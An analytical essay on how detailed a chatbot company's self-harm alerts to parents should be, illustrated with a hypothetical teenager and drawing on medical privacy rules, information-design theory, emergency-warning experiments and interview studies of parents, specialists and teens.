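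It also matters who delivers the warning. In a randomized trial in North Carolina, Landis and colleagues (1992) asked some patients with HIV to notify their partners themselves and offered others the help of health department counselors. In the group offered counselors, 78 of 157 partners learned of their exposure, compared with 10 of 153 in the group asked to notify partners themselves. Patients who tell a partner in person can hardly stay anonymous, which may be one reason so few did it.

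Neither result shows that leaving out a name has no drawbacks, because the studies did not compare an anonymous warning with a fuller one. More partners might have taken a test if they had known who the patient was. The warning also reached them through a trained person who could answer questions and arrange the test, which an automated email cannot do. Leaving out the name also sometimes fails to hide the patient's identity, since someone who has had only one partner in years will know at once who the patient is.

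An alert to Leah's father has to name her, so it cannot be anonymous, but it can follow the same principle as a warning to a patient's partners, which is to include what the recipient needs in order to act. Partners need to know what they were exposed to because this tells them which test to take. The patient's name would satisfy their curiosity but would not change the test. Similarly, Leah's father does not need the name of the person who broke up with her, because it would not tell him what to do.

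### The four steps applied to Leah

Suppose the chatbot company adopts the hospital's procedure. It first writes down the purpose of its alerts to parents, which is to get a nearby adult to check on the teenager soon and stay with her if necessary.

It then decides what information each recipient needs. The reviewer needs enough of the conversation to judge whether Leah is serious, which may include the messages about Sophie. The person or program that sends the alert needs only the reviewer's conclusion and the time. Support staff who take the father's call need to see the alert he received, but not the conversation. The hospital rule is useful because it also limits access within the company. A strict policy on the wording of alerts would not stop an employee from browsing the transcripts.

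A large company sends self-harm alerts routinely, so it sets standard content for them. A level 3 alert seems about right for this purpose, though the exact time is the hardest detail to justify. "This evening" would be nearly as useful and would not tell her father how late she was awake.

Some cases will not fit the template. If Leah had written that she had just swallowed a bottle of tablets, her father would need to know at once so he could tell the ambulance crew. A reviewer could add this fact without including the rest of the conversation. If she had written that her father was hurting her, the reviewer should not send him the alert at all. The company needs to set criteria for such cases in advance, since a reviewer with an hour or less will not have time to work them out.

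Staged disclosure, which means holding back the remaining details until a stated condition is met, would be compatible with this procedure but is not part of it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

HIPAA does not bind most chatbot companies. According to the law firm Groom Law Group (2024), its privacy rules cover healthcare providers, health plans, and the "business associates" that perform services for them. A company that runs a chatbot for a hospital may count as a business associate, but a company that runs an ordinary consumer chatbot generally does not, even if Leah discusses the same thing with its chatbot. The consumer company can borrow the four steps, but no health regulator will check whether it follows them.

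The deference given to clinicians is also hard to extend to the company's reviewer. A therapist who judges that a patient is in danger has training and has usually met the patient, while the reviewer may have neither advantage. If anything, the reviewer's uncertainty is a reason to write the alert more cautiously than a therapist would.

A parent isn't a clinician, so the exception for treatment does not justify sending Leah's father the transcript. A doctor who receives too much information can ignore most of it and has a duty to keep it confidential. But Leah's father lives with her, may be hurt by what he reads, and can take away her phone.

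But HIPAA generally lets a provider disclose a minor's information to a parent as the child's personal representative, subject to state law. Disclosures to the patient are exempt from the minimum necessary rule, and for most purposes a parent in that role is treated as the patient. If Leah had said the same things to a doctor, her father might therefore have been entitled to read much of the record. There are exceptions, such as when a minor can legally consent to the care on her own or when the provider reasonably believes that the parent may endanger her. Still, anyone who cites HIPAA in favor of short alerts to parents has to acknowledge that it often gives parents more information than a short alert would.

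Even if HIPAA covered every chatbot, what counts as "necessary" would still depend on the purpose, and a company can choose among several respectable purposes.

| Purpose of telling Leah's father | What becomes necessary | Likely disclosure level |
|---|---|---|
| To have an adult check on her tonight | Who she is, the concern and how soon to act | 3 |
| To help him decide whether she needs a hospital | Also whether she has hurt herself and whether she mentioned a plan | 4 |
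| To help him understand why she is unhappy | Also the breakup | 4 |
| To let him judge whether the reviewer misread her | The passage itself | 5 |

A caring parent might want any of the four. A company that prefers to send transcripts can adopt the purpose in the last row and correctly claim that it sends the minimum. The standard would constrain the company only if it had to commit publicly to a narrow purpose and defend that choice.

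Hospitals have also had trouble defining "minimum necessary." The American Health Information Management Association, a professional body, surveyed its members for the committee's 2016 hearing, and 306 hospitals and health systems responded. About half had policies on minimum necessary and a process for checking requests against them. Although the standard had been in force for 13 years, fewer than a third had a working definition of the term or standard protocols for deciding what to disclose. Among those whose contractors made disclosures for them, fewer than half knew what criteria the contractors used. The survey covered mainly acute care hospitals, and the committee heard nothing from doctors' practices or nursing homes, so the results may not apply to them.

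Witnesses disagreed about the remedy. Some asked for a standard definition of "minimum necessary", while others thought a flexible test of reasonableness would better fit the range of situations. One witness warned that hospitals would be overwhelmed if they had to write a protocol for every type of disclosure. NCVHS recommended a list of criteria, a procedure for applying them, and oversight of the results. It also asked HHS to explain what counts as a specific justification for sending an entire record. Congress had told HHS to issue new guidance on the standard by August 2010, but HHS still had not done so six years later.

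The letter also describes how senders come to send too much. When insurers ask for documents to support a claim, some providers send the whole record and let the insurer pick out what it needs, which saves the provider the work of selecting. An AI company has the same temptation, since sending a transcript requires no summary and nobody can accuse the company of leaving something out. But it has less excuse than a hospital, because it sends only a handful of kinds of alert and could write a protocol for each in an afternoon.

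The committee saw a deeper problem in research where investigators search large datasets without knowing what they are looking for. In such research, the minimum necessary "may be as much data as can be obtained". Similarly, a father who does not know what is wrong with his daughter cannot say which messages matter, so every message can look necessary to him. The four steps do not solve this problem because they include no test of whether an extra detail would change how he approaches her.

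## What is the least an alert must say, in theory?

An extra detail can help Leah's father only if it might change what he does. Information design, a branch of economics, studies what someone with information should tell a person who has to act on it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender needs no more different messages than the recipient has actions. However much the company knows, three messages are enough if Leah's father can only wait, talk to her or act at once.

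### From actions to messages

The proof starts with any set of messages and merges those that lead to the same action. Suppose the company could send the father any of 1,000 summaries, of which 600 would lead him to talk to Leah, 300 to wait, and 100 to take her to hospital. Now the company replaces each of the 600 with the words "talk to her". He knows less, because he can't tell which summary the company would have written. But talking was his best choice after every one of the 600, so it is still his best choice when he knows only that it was one of them.

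Sometimes even fewer messages are enough. Aybas and Turkel (2019) show in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* that the sender needs no more messages than the number of actions or the number of possible situations, whichever is smaller. If all that matters is whether Leah is in danger, two messages are enough even for a father with ten options. They also prove that going from k messages to k + 1 can add at most 2/(k − 1) times the sender's payoff from k messages. A third message can therefore add at most twice the payoff from two, and a sixth at most half the payoff from five.

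The argument from actions to messages depends on several assumptions:

- The company and the father agree beforehand on how likely each situation is.
- The father knows the rule by which the company chooses its messages, and the company follows it.
- He draws the right conclusions from the message and then does what is best by his own standards.
- The company can use any rule it likes, using the information costs the father nothing, and there is one sender and one occasion. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, a survey of the field, list these conditions.

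A chatbot company could meet the assumption of a known rule by publishing what it means by "urgent", much as the school in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example commits itself to a coarse grading policy. The explanation would be on a public page about all alerts, so it would reveal nothing about Leah.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Of the cases that lead to an alert, 60% involve no danger, 30% distress and 10% imminent danger. The table shows how bad each response is in each situation, in arbitrary units. Acting at once might mean staying with the teenager all night or going to an emergency department.

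| Response | No danger (60%) | Distress (30%) | Imminent danger (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Talk | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Act at once | 5 | 3 | 0 |

A bare alert tells parents nothing beyond the fact that it arrived, so they have only the percentages to go on. The expected loss from each response is its average loss, weighted by how likely each situation is:

- Wait: 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 13
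- Talk: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.6
- Act at once: 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.9

Acting at once is the best choice, although it is an overreaction in 90 out of 100 cases. A parent who took "please check in" literally and only talked would do slightly worse on average.

Now suppose the company adds an accurate label, "urgent" or "not urgent". Parents act after "urgent" and lose nothing. They talk after "not urgent", and the only loss comes from the 60 unnecessary conversations, so the expected loss falls to 0.6. With three accurate levels, every parent does the right thing and the loss is 0.

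The next table also gives the amount of information in each label, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The urgency label carries less than one bit because the answer is "not urgent" nine times out of ten.

| What the alert adds | Best responses | Expected loss | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always act | 3.9 | 0 |
| Urgent or not urgent | Act or talk | 0.6 | 0.47 |
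| Some danger or none | Act or wait | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| All three levels | Act, talk or wait | 0 | 1.3 |

Once the father has an accurate urgency label, no summary, excerpt or transcript can reduce his loss by more than another 0.6, because the loss can't fall below zero. If the company knew that a teenager was in no danger (the third level), it would have no reason to send an alert, so a perfect system would send only 40 of the 100.

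Real labels contain mistakes. Suppose the company labels 2 of the 10 imminent cases "not urgent" and 9 of the other 90 "urgent" (6 with no danger and 3 with distress). Parents should still act after "urgent" and talk after "not urgent", but the expected loss is now 1.73, and nearly half of it comes from the two mislabeled imminent cases. Even so, the label more than halves the loss from a bare alert.

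### When is one alert more informative than another?

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source of information is at least as informative as another if people can do at least as well with it in every possible decision, whatever their losses. If somebody can produce source B by blurring source A, which means merging its categories or adding random errors, then A is at least as informative as B. Blackwell proved the converse for cases with two possible situations, and his *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a more general proof.

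The label with mistakes is a blurred version of the accurate one, so no parent could make better decisions with it. An accurate summary is likewise a blurred version of the transcript. By Blackwell's standard, a father with the transcript can always decide at least as well as one with the summary, since he can ignore whatever he doesn't need. The case for a short alert has to rest on something else, such as Leah's privacy or how real parents read a long message at midnight.

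Blackwell's standard often can't rank two short alerts. For example, neither "urgent or not urgent" nor "some danger or none" is a blurred version of the other. With the losses in the table, the urgency label is better, with a loss of 0.6 against 0.9. But if the loss from a needless conversation were 2 instead of 1, perhaps because the teenager would stop confiding in her parents, the urgency label's loss would be 1.2 and the other label would be better. A company can't choose the best two-word label without some idea of how much mistakes harm the families who receive it.

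### Short alerts can still steer people

An alert can be designed to sway its reader even if it has only a few possible messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation was designed, but half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, even though the report has only two possible results.

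A company that mainly feared blame for a death could get a similar effect by saying less. A bare alert makes all 100 parents in the example act at once, whereas an accurate urgency label would make only 10 do so. Leah's father would send her to hospital partly because the company wanted to protect itself, and the company could say it withheld details out of respect for her privacy.

Recipients who have their own information are harder to steer. In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) imagine a regulator who wants to stop a depositor from withdrawing money from a bank that may be insolvent. If the depositor would gain 0.9 by staying with a solvent bank and lose 1 by staying with an insolvent one, the regulator can word its reports so that an uninformed depositor stays in 90% of the cases where the bank is insolvent. By their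 formula, this falls to 57% if the depositor has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. A father has similar hints if he has noticed how his daughter has been eating and sleeping.

### When three messages are not enough

Leah's father may know something that the monitor doesn't. Suppose she is writing a play about a girl who hurts herself and has told him about it, but the reviewer has seen only one speech. Bergemann and Morris's survey shows that if the company can't find out what he knows, it has to send a plan that covers each possibility. The plan could be "If she is writing fiction about self-harm, ask her about it tomorrow; otherwise, talk with her tonight." With three actions and two possibilities for what he knows, there are nine such plans, so the messages can outnumber the actions.

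The extra field here is a line of context, such as "this passage may be fiction". It prompts the father to use what he knows and reveals little about Leah. An excerpt would let him recognize the speech but would reveal far more about her.

The company could also ask the parent before it decides what to say. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) found that asking adds nothing in their model when the recipient has two possible actions, because one message for everyone can achieve the same results. The paper's supplement shows that with more than two actions, tailoring the message to the answer can generally achieve more. A parent who can wait, talk or act has three, so asking could help.

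If parents may distrust the label, the alert needs a different field. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank that sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes a message chosen by a political leader, while the firm reading it can't tell which it has received. Suppose, similarly, that a chatbot company labels cases honestly half the time and otherwise marks every case urgent because it fears lawsuits. Parents should still act when they see "urgent", but the expected loss rises from 0.6 to 2.25. A father who suspects this needs a reason to believe the label. The company could tell him that a trained person reviewed the case, and how often its past "urgent" alerts were right, without disclosing anything about Leah.

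An excerpt would also be evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow's results still hold if the sender may conceal information, as long as the recipient can verify whatever the sender discloses. But the father can't verify an excerpt without confronting Leah with it, so the company's record is better to try first.

Sometimes the father knows what to do but not how to do it. If Leah has swallowed tablets, the ambulance crew will want to know which ones, and if she has left the house, he needs to know where she went. The "Act at once" row in the table covers several actions, and under the argument from actions to messages, each can have its own message. The extra field gives the fact that determines which action to take, such as a substance or a place.

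This test is harder to apply to a conversation. There are thousands of ways to talk to a daughter, and a father who knew about Sophie might at least avoid asking about boyfriends. If each way counts as a separate action, the theorem permits thousands of messages and hardly limits the alert. The limit of three comes from treating all conversations as one action, which is reasonable only if the details would make little difference to how well parents talk. Testing that assumption requires evidence from real recipients, because mathematics can't settle it.

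Parents also weigh losses differently. Suppose a family without health insurance puts the loss from a needless emergency visit at 10 instead of 5. After a bare alert, acting now has an expected loss of 6.9 for them, so they would talk, while an insured family would act. An accurate urgency label removes this difference, because both families would act after "urgent" and talk after "not urgent".

The urgency label is not enough for a father who thinks teenage misery passes by itself and puts the loss from ignoring it at 1 instead of 10. He would wait after a "not urgent" alert. If all parents felt as he does, 30 distressed teenagers in every 100 would get no conversation. He needs the third level, which separates distress from no danger. If he knew that his daughter was distressed, he would talk to her even with the loss at 1.

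If the company knows only that parents differ, it can describe the situation and let them choose. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about recipients who are not neutral about risk. Recommending an action may not be enough for them, but the sender can recommend a belief instead, and needs at most as many messages as there are possible situations. In an alert, this would mean adding a field that states confidence, such as "about half of the alerts like this one involve immediate danger".

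### Why bits don't measure privacy

The alert that leads to the right action in the fewest bits may still expose something private, because bits measure how much uncertainty a message removes, regardless of what the uncertainty was about. If every minute of the day is equally likely, the exact time at which Leah wrote her message carries about 10.5 bits, while whether she dates girls carries at most one. If her father had thought there was a 5% chance that she did, the answer would carry only 0.29 bits on average. A company that limited its alerts to one bit would have to leave out the time, but could disclose the fact that Leah most wants to keep from her parents.

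The bit counts in the table also leave out what an alert discloses by arriving. If one teenager in 1,000 triggers an alert in a given month, its arrival gives the father about 10 bits of information before he reads it. Bits are also a poor measure of usefulness, since "some danger or none" carries twice as many as the urgency label but helps the parent less.

Some economists instead start with the fact to be protected. *Private Private Information* (2021) studies how a message can convey as much as possible about one thing while revealing nothing about another. For example, a recommendation might describe a job applicant's ability without giving any clue to a protected attribute. In Leah's case, the alert would convey as much as possible about the danger and nothing about whom she dates. Leaving out Sophie's name might not be enough. If teenagers who hide a relationship are in danger more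 often than others, even the word "urgent" is slight evidence of a hidden relationship. To remove that evidence, the company would have to make the urgency label less precise, and some parents would then talk when they should have acted.

*Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) relaxes the requirement by allowing a message to reveal a limited amount about the private fact. *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier* (2025) applies Blackwell's ranking under its own privacy limit and finds that every message within the limit is either one of the most informative ones or a blurred version of one. A company that chose such a limit could therefore ignore the blurred versions, unless it had another reason to say less. But it would first have to decide which of Leah's secrets to protect and how strong a hint of each to accept.

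## What do recipients need to know before they act?

People who receive a very short warning often look for more information before they do anything else. They may phone a relative, turn on the television or ask a neighbor. Disaster researchers call this milling. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of American research, lists milling among the causes of delay in getting to safety, along with finding one's family and preparing to leave. The father in the loss table, by contrast, read "urgent" and acted without looking for more information.

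A real father who received a very short alert might call the company, wake Leah's mother, or scroll through Leah's phone. If he found her messages to Sophie, Leah would have lost more privacy than if a longer alert had answered his first questions.

### Longer emergency messages

American officials can send a text warning to every phone in a threatened area. These Wireless Emergency Alerts were originally limited to 90 characters. The level 2 alert about Leah, which gives the type of concern and asks her father to check in, is 89 characters long.

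*Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, tested whether 90 characters were enough for a warning. In a laboratory experiment, 155 adults each read one of four warnings about a release of radiation. Two had 90 characters. One of these presented its contents in the usual order, and the other used an order that had done slightly better in another test. The remaining two warnings had 140 and 1,380 characters. Participants then rated how well they understood the warning, how likely they or others were to be hurt, how it made them feel, and whether they would look for more information before acting. The table shows the share of each group with a high score, meaning one in the upper half of the whole sample.

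| Warning | Understood and believed it | Thought people could be hurt | Felt frightened | Would search first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 characters, usual order | 33% | 38% | 46% | 54% |
| 90 characters, new order | 44% | 59% | 50% | 52% |
| 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 57% | 54% |
| 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 43% | 29% |

The longest warning did significantly better than the usual warning on understanding, sense of danger and searching, and it was no more frightening. Lengthening a warning from 90 to 140 characters made little difference. Only about 40 people read each warning, so the experiment could have missed smaller differences.

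Bean and colleagues think people need enough detail about what to do, and that the length this takes depends on the danger. They don't consider 1,380 characters a special length. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) also found that longer warnings made people less inclined to search for confirmation, but most of the researchers were the same, so this is not independent support.

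A medium-length alert may be enough. START's *Study shows longer emergency text alerts improve safety* describes a later series of eight experiments and six focus groups, in which 280-character warnings did better than 90- or 140-character ones. Several focus group participants found 1,380 characters too long. The level 4 alert about Leah summarizes what she wrote in 195 characters, so even a fairly revealing alert can be short.

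Bean and colleagues also concluded that short warnings could not overcome people's preconceptions about each danger. They gave other participants warnings about radiation, a gunman or a tsunami. With 90-character warnings, 28% of those who read about radiation had a high score for understanding, belief and readiness to decide, compared with 51% of those who read about the tsunami. With 1,380-character warnings, the figures were 62% and 74%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

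Parents have preconceptions about self-harm too. A father who thinks teenagers do it for attention might go back to sleep after a level 2 alert, while one whose sister died by suicide might call an ambulance. A sentence explaining why self-harm deserves a prompt conversation could make their responses more alike without revealing anything more about Leah.

The evidence on whether detailed warnings frighten people is mixed. In *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages* (2018), Sutton, Vos and colleagues showed 401 people one of four warnings about a tsunami approaching California. The longer, more specific warnings improved understanding and made it easier to decide what to do, but they also caused more fear. The paper also describes earlier focus groups in which people became anxious because a warning was too vague for them to tell whether their families were in danger. A vague alert about Leah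 could frighten her father in the same way.

### Which contents matter?

Researchers usually look for five pieces of information in a warning: who sent it, what the danger is, where the danger is, when people must act, and what they should do. In another experiment, with 468 participants, Bean and colleagues left out one piece at a time. The table again shows the share of people with high scores.

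| Left out | Knew what to do | Understood the risk | Thought people could be hurt | Would search first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| Source | 64% | 70% | 62% | 40% |
| Danger | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Place | 59% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| Time | 58% | 68% | 54% | 40% |
| Advice | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |

Advice and a description of the danger mattered most. Without advice, people understood the risk but did not know what to do about it, and more of them intended to search for information first. People who were not told what the danger was had a fair idea of what to do but were less likely to think anyone could be hurt. Leaving out the source, place or time had no clear effect on these answers.

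"Please check in with Leah" gives advice but does not name the danger. Going by the experiment, her father would know what to do but might not think the situation was serious, and might wait until breakfast. If the alert mentioned only self-harm, he would be worried but would not know how to begin. The results therefore favor giving him both the type of concern and some advice.

Information about timing seemed more important in a real emergency. In 2014, Bean and colleagues interviewed 496 people who had received an alert about a severe flood in Boulder, Colorado, the previous September. Those who remembered getting more information about when the flood would arrive said they had started avoiding the flooded areas sooner. Neither the alert's other contents nor fear was clearly related to how soon people did this.

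People who had received a message with a link to more information began avoiding the flooded areas after 112 minutes on average, compared with 298 minutes for the rest. The survey can't show that the link or the information about timing made anyone act faster, because the times varied enormously, people were recalling them months later, and those who got a link may have differed in other ways.

Boulder's residents needed to know when the flood would arrive. The closest equivalent in Leah's alert is the word "tonight", since "11:40 p.m." is the time of something that had already happened.

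Wording matters even when all five contents are present. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared warnings built from a standard set of phrases with the kind that officials already send. The experiment covered five dangers, including blackouts and chemical releases, and had 973 participants from New York City, according to Sutton (2025). People understood the standard-phrase warnings better, believed them more and were more confident that they could protect themselves, even when the officials' warnings also included all five contents.

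Cutting words to save space can also change the meaning. One of the 140-character warnings in the 2014 research contained the phrase "Denver PD Shelter now", and some readers thought they should look for a shelter run by the police. Most real alerts also leave out at least one of the five contents. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023) examined 6,080 alerts and found all five in only 8.5% of them.

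A chatbot company has no 90-character limit. It could send Leah's father this level 3 alert:

"Something Leah wrote to our chatbot this evening may be a sign of self-harm. A trained reviewer read it and was fairly sure, but not certain. Please talk with her tonight. Begin by asking how she has been feeling, and listen before you suggest anything. If you are worried about suicide, ask her directly. If she has taken something or is badly hurt, call 911. For advice at any hour, call the number below."

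This is about twice as long as the level 4 alert but reveals much less about Leah, because most of the extra words are about what her father should do.

### From storms to a daughter

Most of these experiments measured what people said they would do after reading an imaginary warning. *Wireless Emergency Alert messages*, a study on a college campus, simulated a shooting and an explosion and recorded what recipients did. Only about one in five took protective action immediately. Many people may understand a warning and still wait, so a company can't assume that a parent who has read its alert has acted on it.

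Leah's father may act faster than the people in these studies because he would be acting for his daughter rather than himself. But he may also act more slowly, because an alert about Leah may contradict what he saw at dinner, when she seemed fine, whereas a flood warning makes sense to anyone who lives near a river.

Unlike flood victims, he can also find out more by talking to Leah, which is what the alert recommends. The alert therefore needs less detail than one about a chemical leak, as long as it gets him to start the conversation and gives him some idea of how to have it.

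The experiments also measured only the benefits of extra detail. A fuller description of a flood doesn't embarrass anyone, so the researchers had no reason to measure a loss of privacy. Their results are a good argument for longer advice, but a much weaker one for telling Leah's father more about what she wrote.

### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

In the alert above, the reviewer was "fairly sure, but not certain". Research on control rooms has compared alarms that are only on or off with alarms that also show how likely the danger is.

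In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people do a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for a signal. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using colors or synthetic speech. Such alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and the extra information did not necessarily add to their mental load.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared simple alarms with likelihood alarms. Participants again had two tasks, and some could check an alarm against the raw data. Those with likelihood alarms trusted the system more, followed its alerts more often, and did better at both tasks. Access to the raw data helped participants handle alerts from either kind of alarm, but it made them worse at the other task only when they had simple alarms. Participants did best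 overall when they had both likelihood alarms and access to the data.

More information about likelihood does not always help. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) asked people to judge whether orange or blue dots were more common in an image, with help from an automated aid. They varied how the aid expressed its judgment and how strong the evidence was. They found that the format had no effect on how well people used the aid.

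These experiments resemble the work of the company's reviewers more than the situation of a father who gets an alert in the evening. Reviewers have many flags to work through and can open each conversation to check. A monitor that showed them how likely each danger was might help them decide which conversations to read first.

Leah's father may receive only one alert in his life, so he can't learn how often "fairly sure" turns out to be right. A figure from the company's past alerts would probably help him more. Checking the raw data took laboratory participants only time and attention, but for him the raw data would be the transcript, and most of the harm from reading it would fall on Leah. He also has no second task that checking would interrupt.

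### Exposure notices without a name or place

During the Covid-19 pandemic, phone apps alerted millions of people that they had been near someone with the virus. These were close to level 3 alerts. They identified the danger and gave instructions on what to do and for how long, but left out what people would have been most curious about, which was who the person was and where the contact had happened.

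England and Wales had one of the largest of these systems. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The Epidemiological Impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, reported that the app had about 16.5 million regular users and sent about 1.7 million notices in its first months. They estimated that 6% of the people notified later had symptoms and tested positive, roughly the same share as among contacts found by human tracers. Most recipients therefore had to change their plans because of a risk that did not lead to a confirmed illness.

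Enough recipients seem to have isolated to slow the epidemic. The researchers estimated that the app prevented 284,000 cases by one method and 594,000 by another. The lower figure came from a model that had to assume how well people isolated. The higher one came from comparing neighboring areas with different levels of app use, where other differences between residents might explain part of the effect. Neither method measured whether a particular person stayed at home after a notice, and the app's privacy protections made that hard to find out.

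In *Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications With Earlier Time to Quarantine*, Ballouz, Menges and colleagues (2021) surveyed 261 close contacts of infected people in Zurich. Among contacts who did not live with the infected person, those who received an app warning went into quarantine about a day earlier than the others. However, human tracers had also reached these contacts, and people who install such an app may be more careful anyway. The result suggests that an anonymous notice can lead people to quarantine sooner, but not that it would be enough without a phone call.

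People who received exposure notices seem to have acted without knowing who had exposed them, as with the warnings about HIV. But they could take a test and find out within days whether they were infected. A father has no test for whether his daughter is safe, and what he should do depends on what she says.

### What parents and specialists ask for

Interviews are the main evidence on what people want from alerts about teenagers. In their main study, Yu and colleagues interviewed eight parents and 13 specialists in developmental psychology. Each participant read about four excerpts from conversations that people aged 13 to 21 had on Character.ai, a service for chatting with invented characters.

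Parents tended to react to a single event, such as one mention of suicide, while specialists paid more attention to whether a worrying subject came up repeatedly or was getting worse. One specialist suggested responding to a passing mention of self-harm with a crisis line and notifying parents if it became a pattern. Another thought any mention of suicide called for a report, as it would in a counseling session.

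Leah's message fits both approaches. It mentions self-harm, which would be enough for most of the parents, and the words "again" and "some nights" suggest a pattern. The groups would disagree about a message that mentioned self-harm without suggesting a pattern, and the company would have to choose between their approaches before writing the alert.

Parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as emergencies, and one asked for notice of "even the most minor conversation". Specialists generally wanted to involve parents only in a crisis. They thought some parents would overreact or lack the skills to help, and several preferred to connect the teenager with professional support.

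There was more agreement about what an alert should contain. Participants asked for:

- an overview of the conversation and what the monitor had flagged;
- a level of risk, perhaps as a color code;
- how often the behavior had happened;
- questions to ask, and advice suited to the particular problem.

The overview would make this a level 4 alert, but the other requests would fit into level 3. Neither group wanted raw transcripts in an alert, though some parents imagined settings that would let them read the logs. Parents may therefore want access to more than they want an alert to contain.

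The sample was small, and the researchers counted parents who were also specialists only as specialists, which may have blurred the comparison. Participants also read conversations from other people's children during a paid interview. A parent who has just learned that their own child may be suicidal might react differently, either wanting every detail or being too frightened to read past the first line.

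Other professionals raise a doubt about sending alerts to parents at all. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with young people in difficulty, and showed them invented messages from children with replies from real chatbots. Most participants wanted chatbots to lead young people to human help, but some objected to replies that assumed a parent was safe to talk to. Even these experienced people could not agree about the right recipient from a single message. When one reply sent a child to their mother, one participant approved and another thought it could be very dangerous.

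The same interviews suggest that labels can make young people less willing to talk. One participant said that young people play down what has happened to them and withdraw when somebody calls it abuse or neglect. Another thought that telling children that school staff are mandatory reporters, who must by law report suspected abuse, would scare them out of asking for help. If Leah's father reads "self-harm" in the alert and repeats the term to her, she may deny everything. The alert includes the type of concern to inform him, and its advice could suggest gentler words to use with her.

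### What teenagers ask for

Teenagers are less willing than their parents to have teenagers' messages read. In earlier research that Yu and colleagues review, both generations accepted that teenagers needed some privacy, but parents did not think any digital possession should be exempt from monitoring, while teenagers strongly defended the privacy of their text messages. Another study they cite found that 76% of children's online reviews of parental control apps gave one star. People who are angry about an app are more likely to review it, so the figure doesn't show that three quarters of children object to monitoring.

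Teenagers who helped design software for detecting risks in private messages asked for control over it. Ma and colleagues based the software on design work with 20 adolescents, who wanted it to report risks openly and not act as surveillance. Seven teenagers aged 15 to 17 then advised the team for over a year and asked for, among other things, clearer privacy controls.

Safety experts who reviewed that software worried that telling someone about a risk would not be enough to get a useful response. The same worry applies to an alert to a parent. A father can learn that Leah is in danger and still not know how to help her, and more detail about the danger wouldn't necessarily tell him.

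Participants in Yu and colleagues' study also described a chatbot that asks a teenager, after a difficult conversation, whether she would like to talk to someone she trusts. She could then tell that person her worry without showing them the conversation. This would let Leah control what her father learned, but only if she said yes on a night when she might want to be left alone.

None of these studies asked teenagers to choose between a one-line alert, a summary and a transcript. Leah might prefer the one-line alert because it reveals the least, or she might prefer a summary that mentioned she had no plan, if it stopped her father from calling an ambulance.

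### Do people respond best to the alerts they prefer?

Bean and colleagues asked a group of emergency managers which warning length they favored. The managers acknowledged that only the 1,380-character warning contained enough information for people to protect themselves properly, but they preferred 140 characters because they believed the public doesn't read. In the experiment, however, the 140-character warning did little better than the shorter ones.

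Parents who ask for an overview of the conversation may be mistaken in a similar way. An overview would probably make them feel better informed, but none of these studies tested whether it changes what they do the night they get the alert. The emergency experiments suggest that advice, which parents also asked for, is more likely to change what they do.

What people want still matters because it affects whether they use the system at all. A parent who finds the alerts too vague may install software that copies every message, and a teenager who thinks they reveal too much may move to a chatbot that sends none. An experiment that began when the alert arrived would not capture either of these choices.

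A company could test how the amount of detail in an alert affects what parents do. After its reviewers decided that a case needed an alert, it could randomly send some parents only the type of concern and advice, and send others the same message with a short summary. A week later, it could ask the parents whether they talked to their child that night, how the conversation went, and whether they searched the child's phone. It would need to ask the teenagers the same questions, because they may remember the conversation very differently.

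## What do the alerts now in use say, and do they arrive?

OpenAI and Meta both send families level 2 alerts, which name the type of concern but don't include the conversation itself. Google is building its own alerts. When testers posed as teenagers in crisis on ChatGPT, most of their conversations produced no alert.

### What each company sends

OpenAI's alerts to parents covered only self-harm when they began in September 2025. In July 2026 the company also began alerting parents when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. Fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger don't trigger this alert, according to an update in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of OpenAI's launch announcement. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised alerts about eating disorders, and these alerts started on September 10.

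Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) announced that Instagram would alert parents when a teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. In July Meta extended the alerts to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, on Instagram, Facebook and Meta Horizon, as 9to5Mac reported. Parents in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada got these alerts first, and Meta plans to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026.

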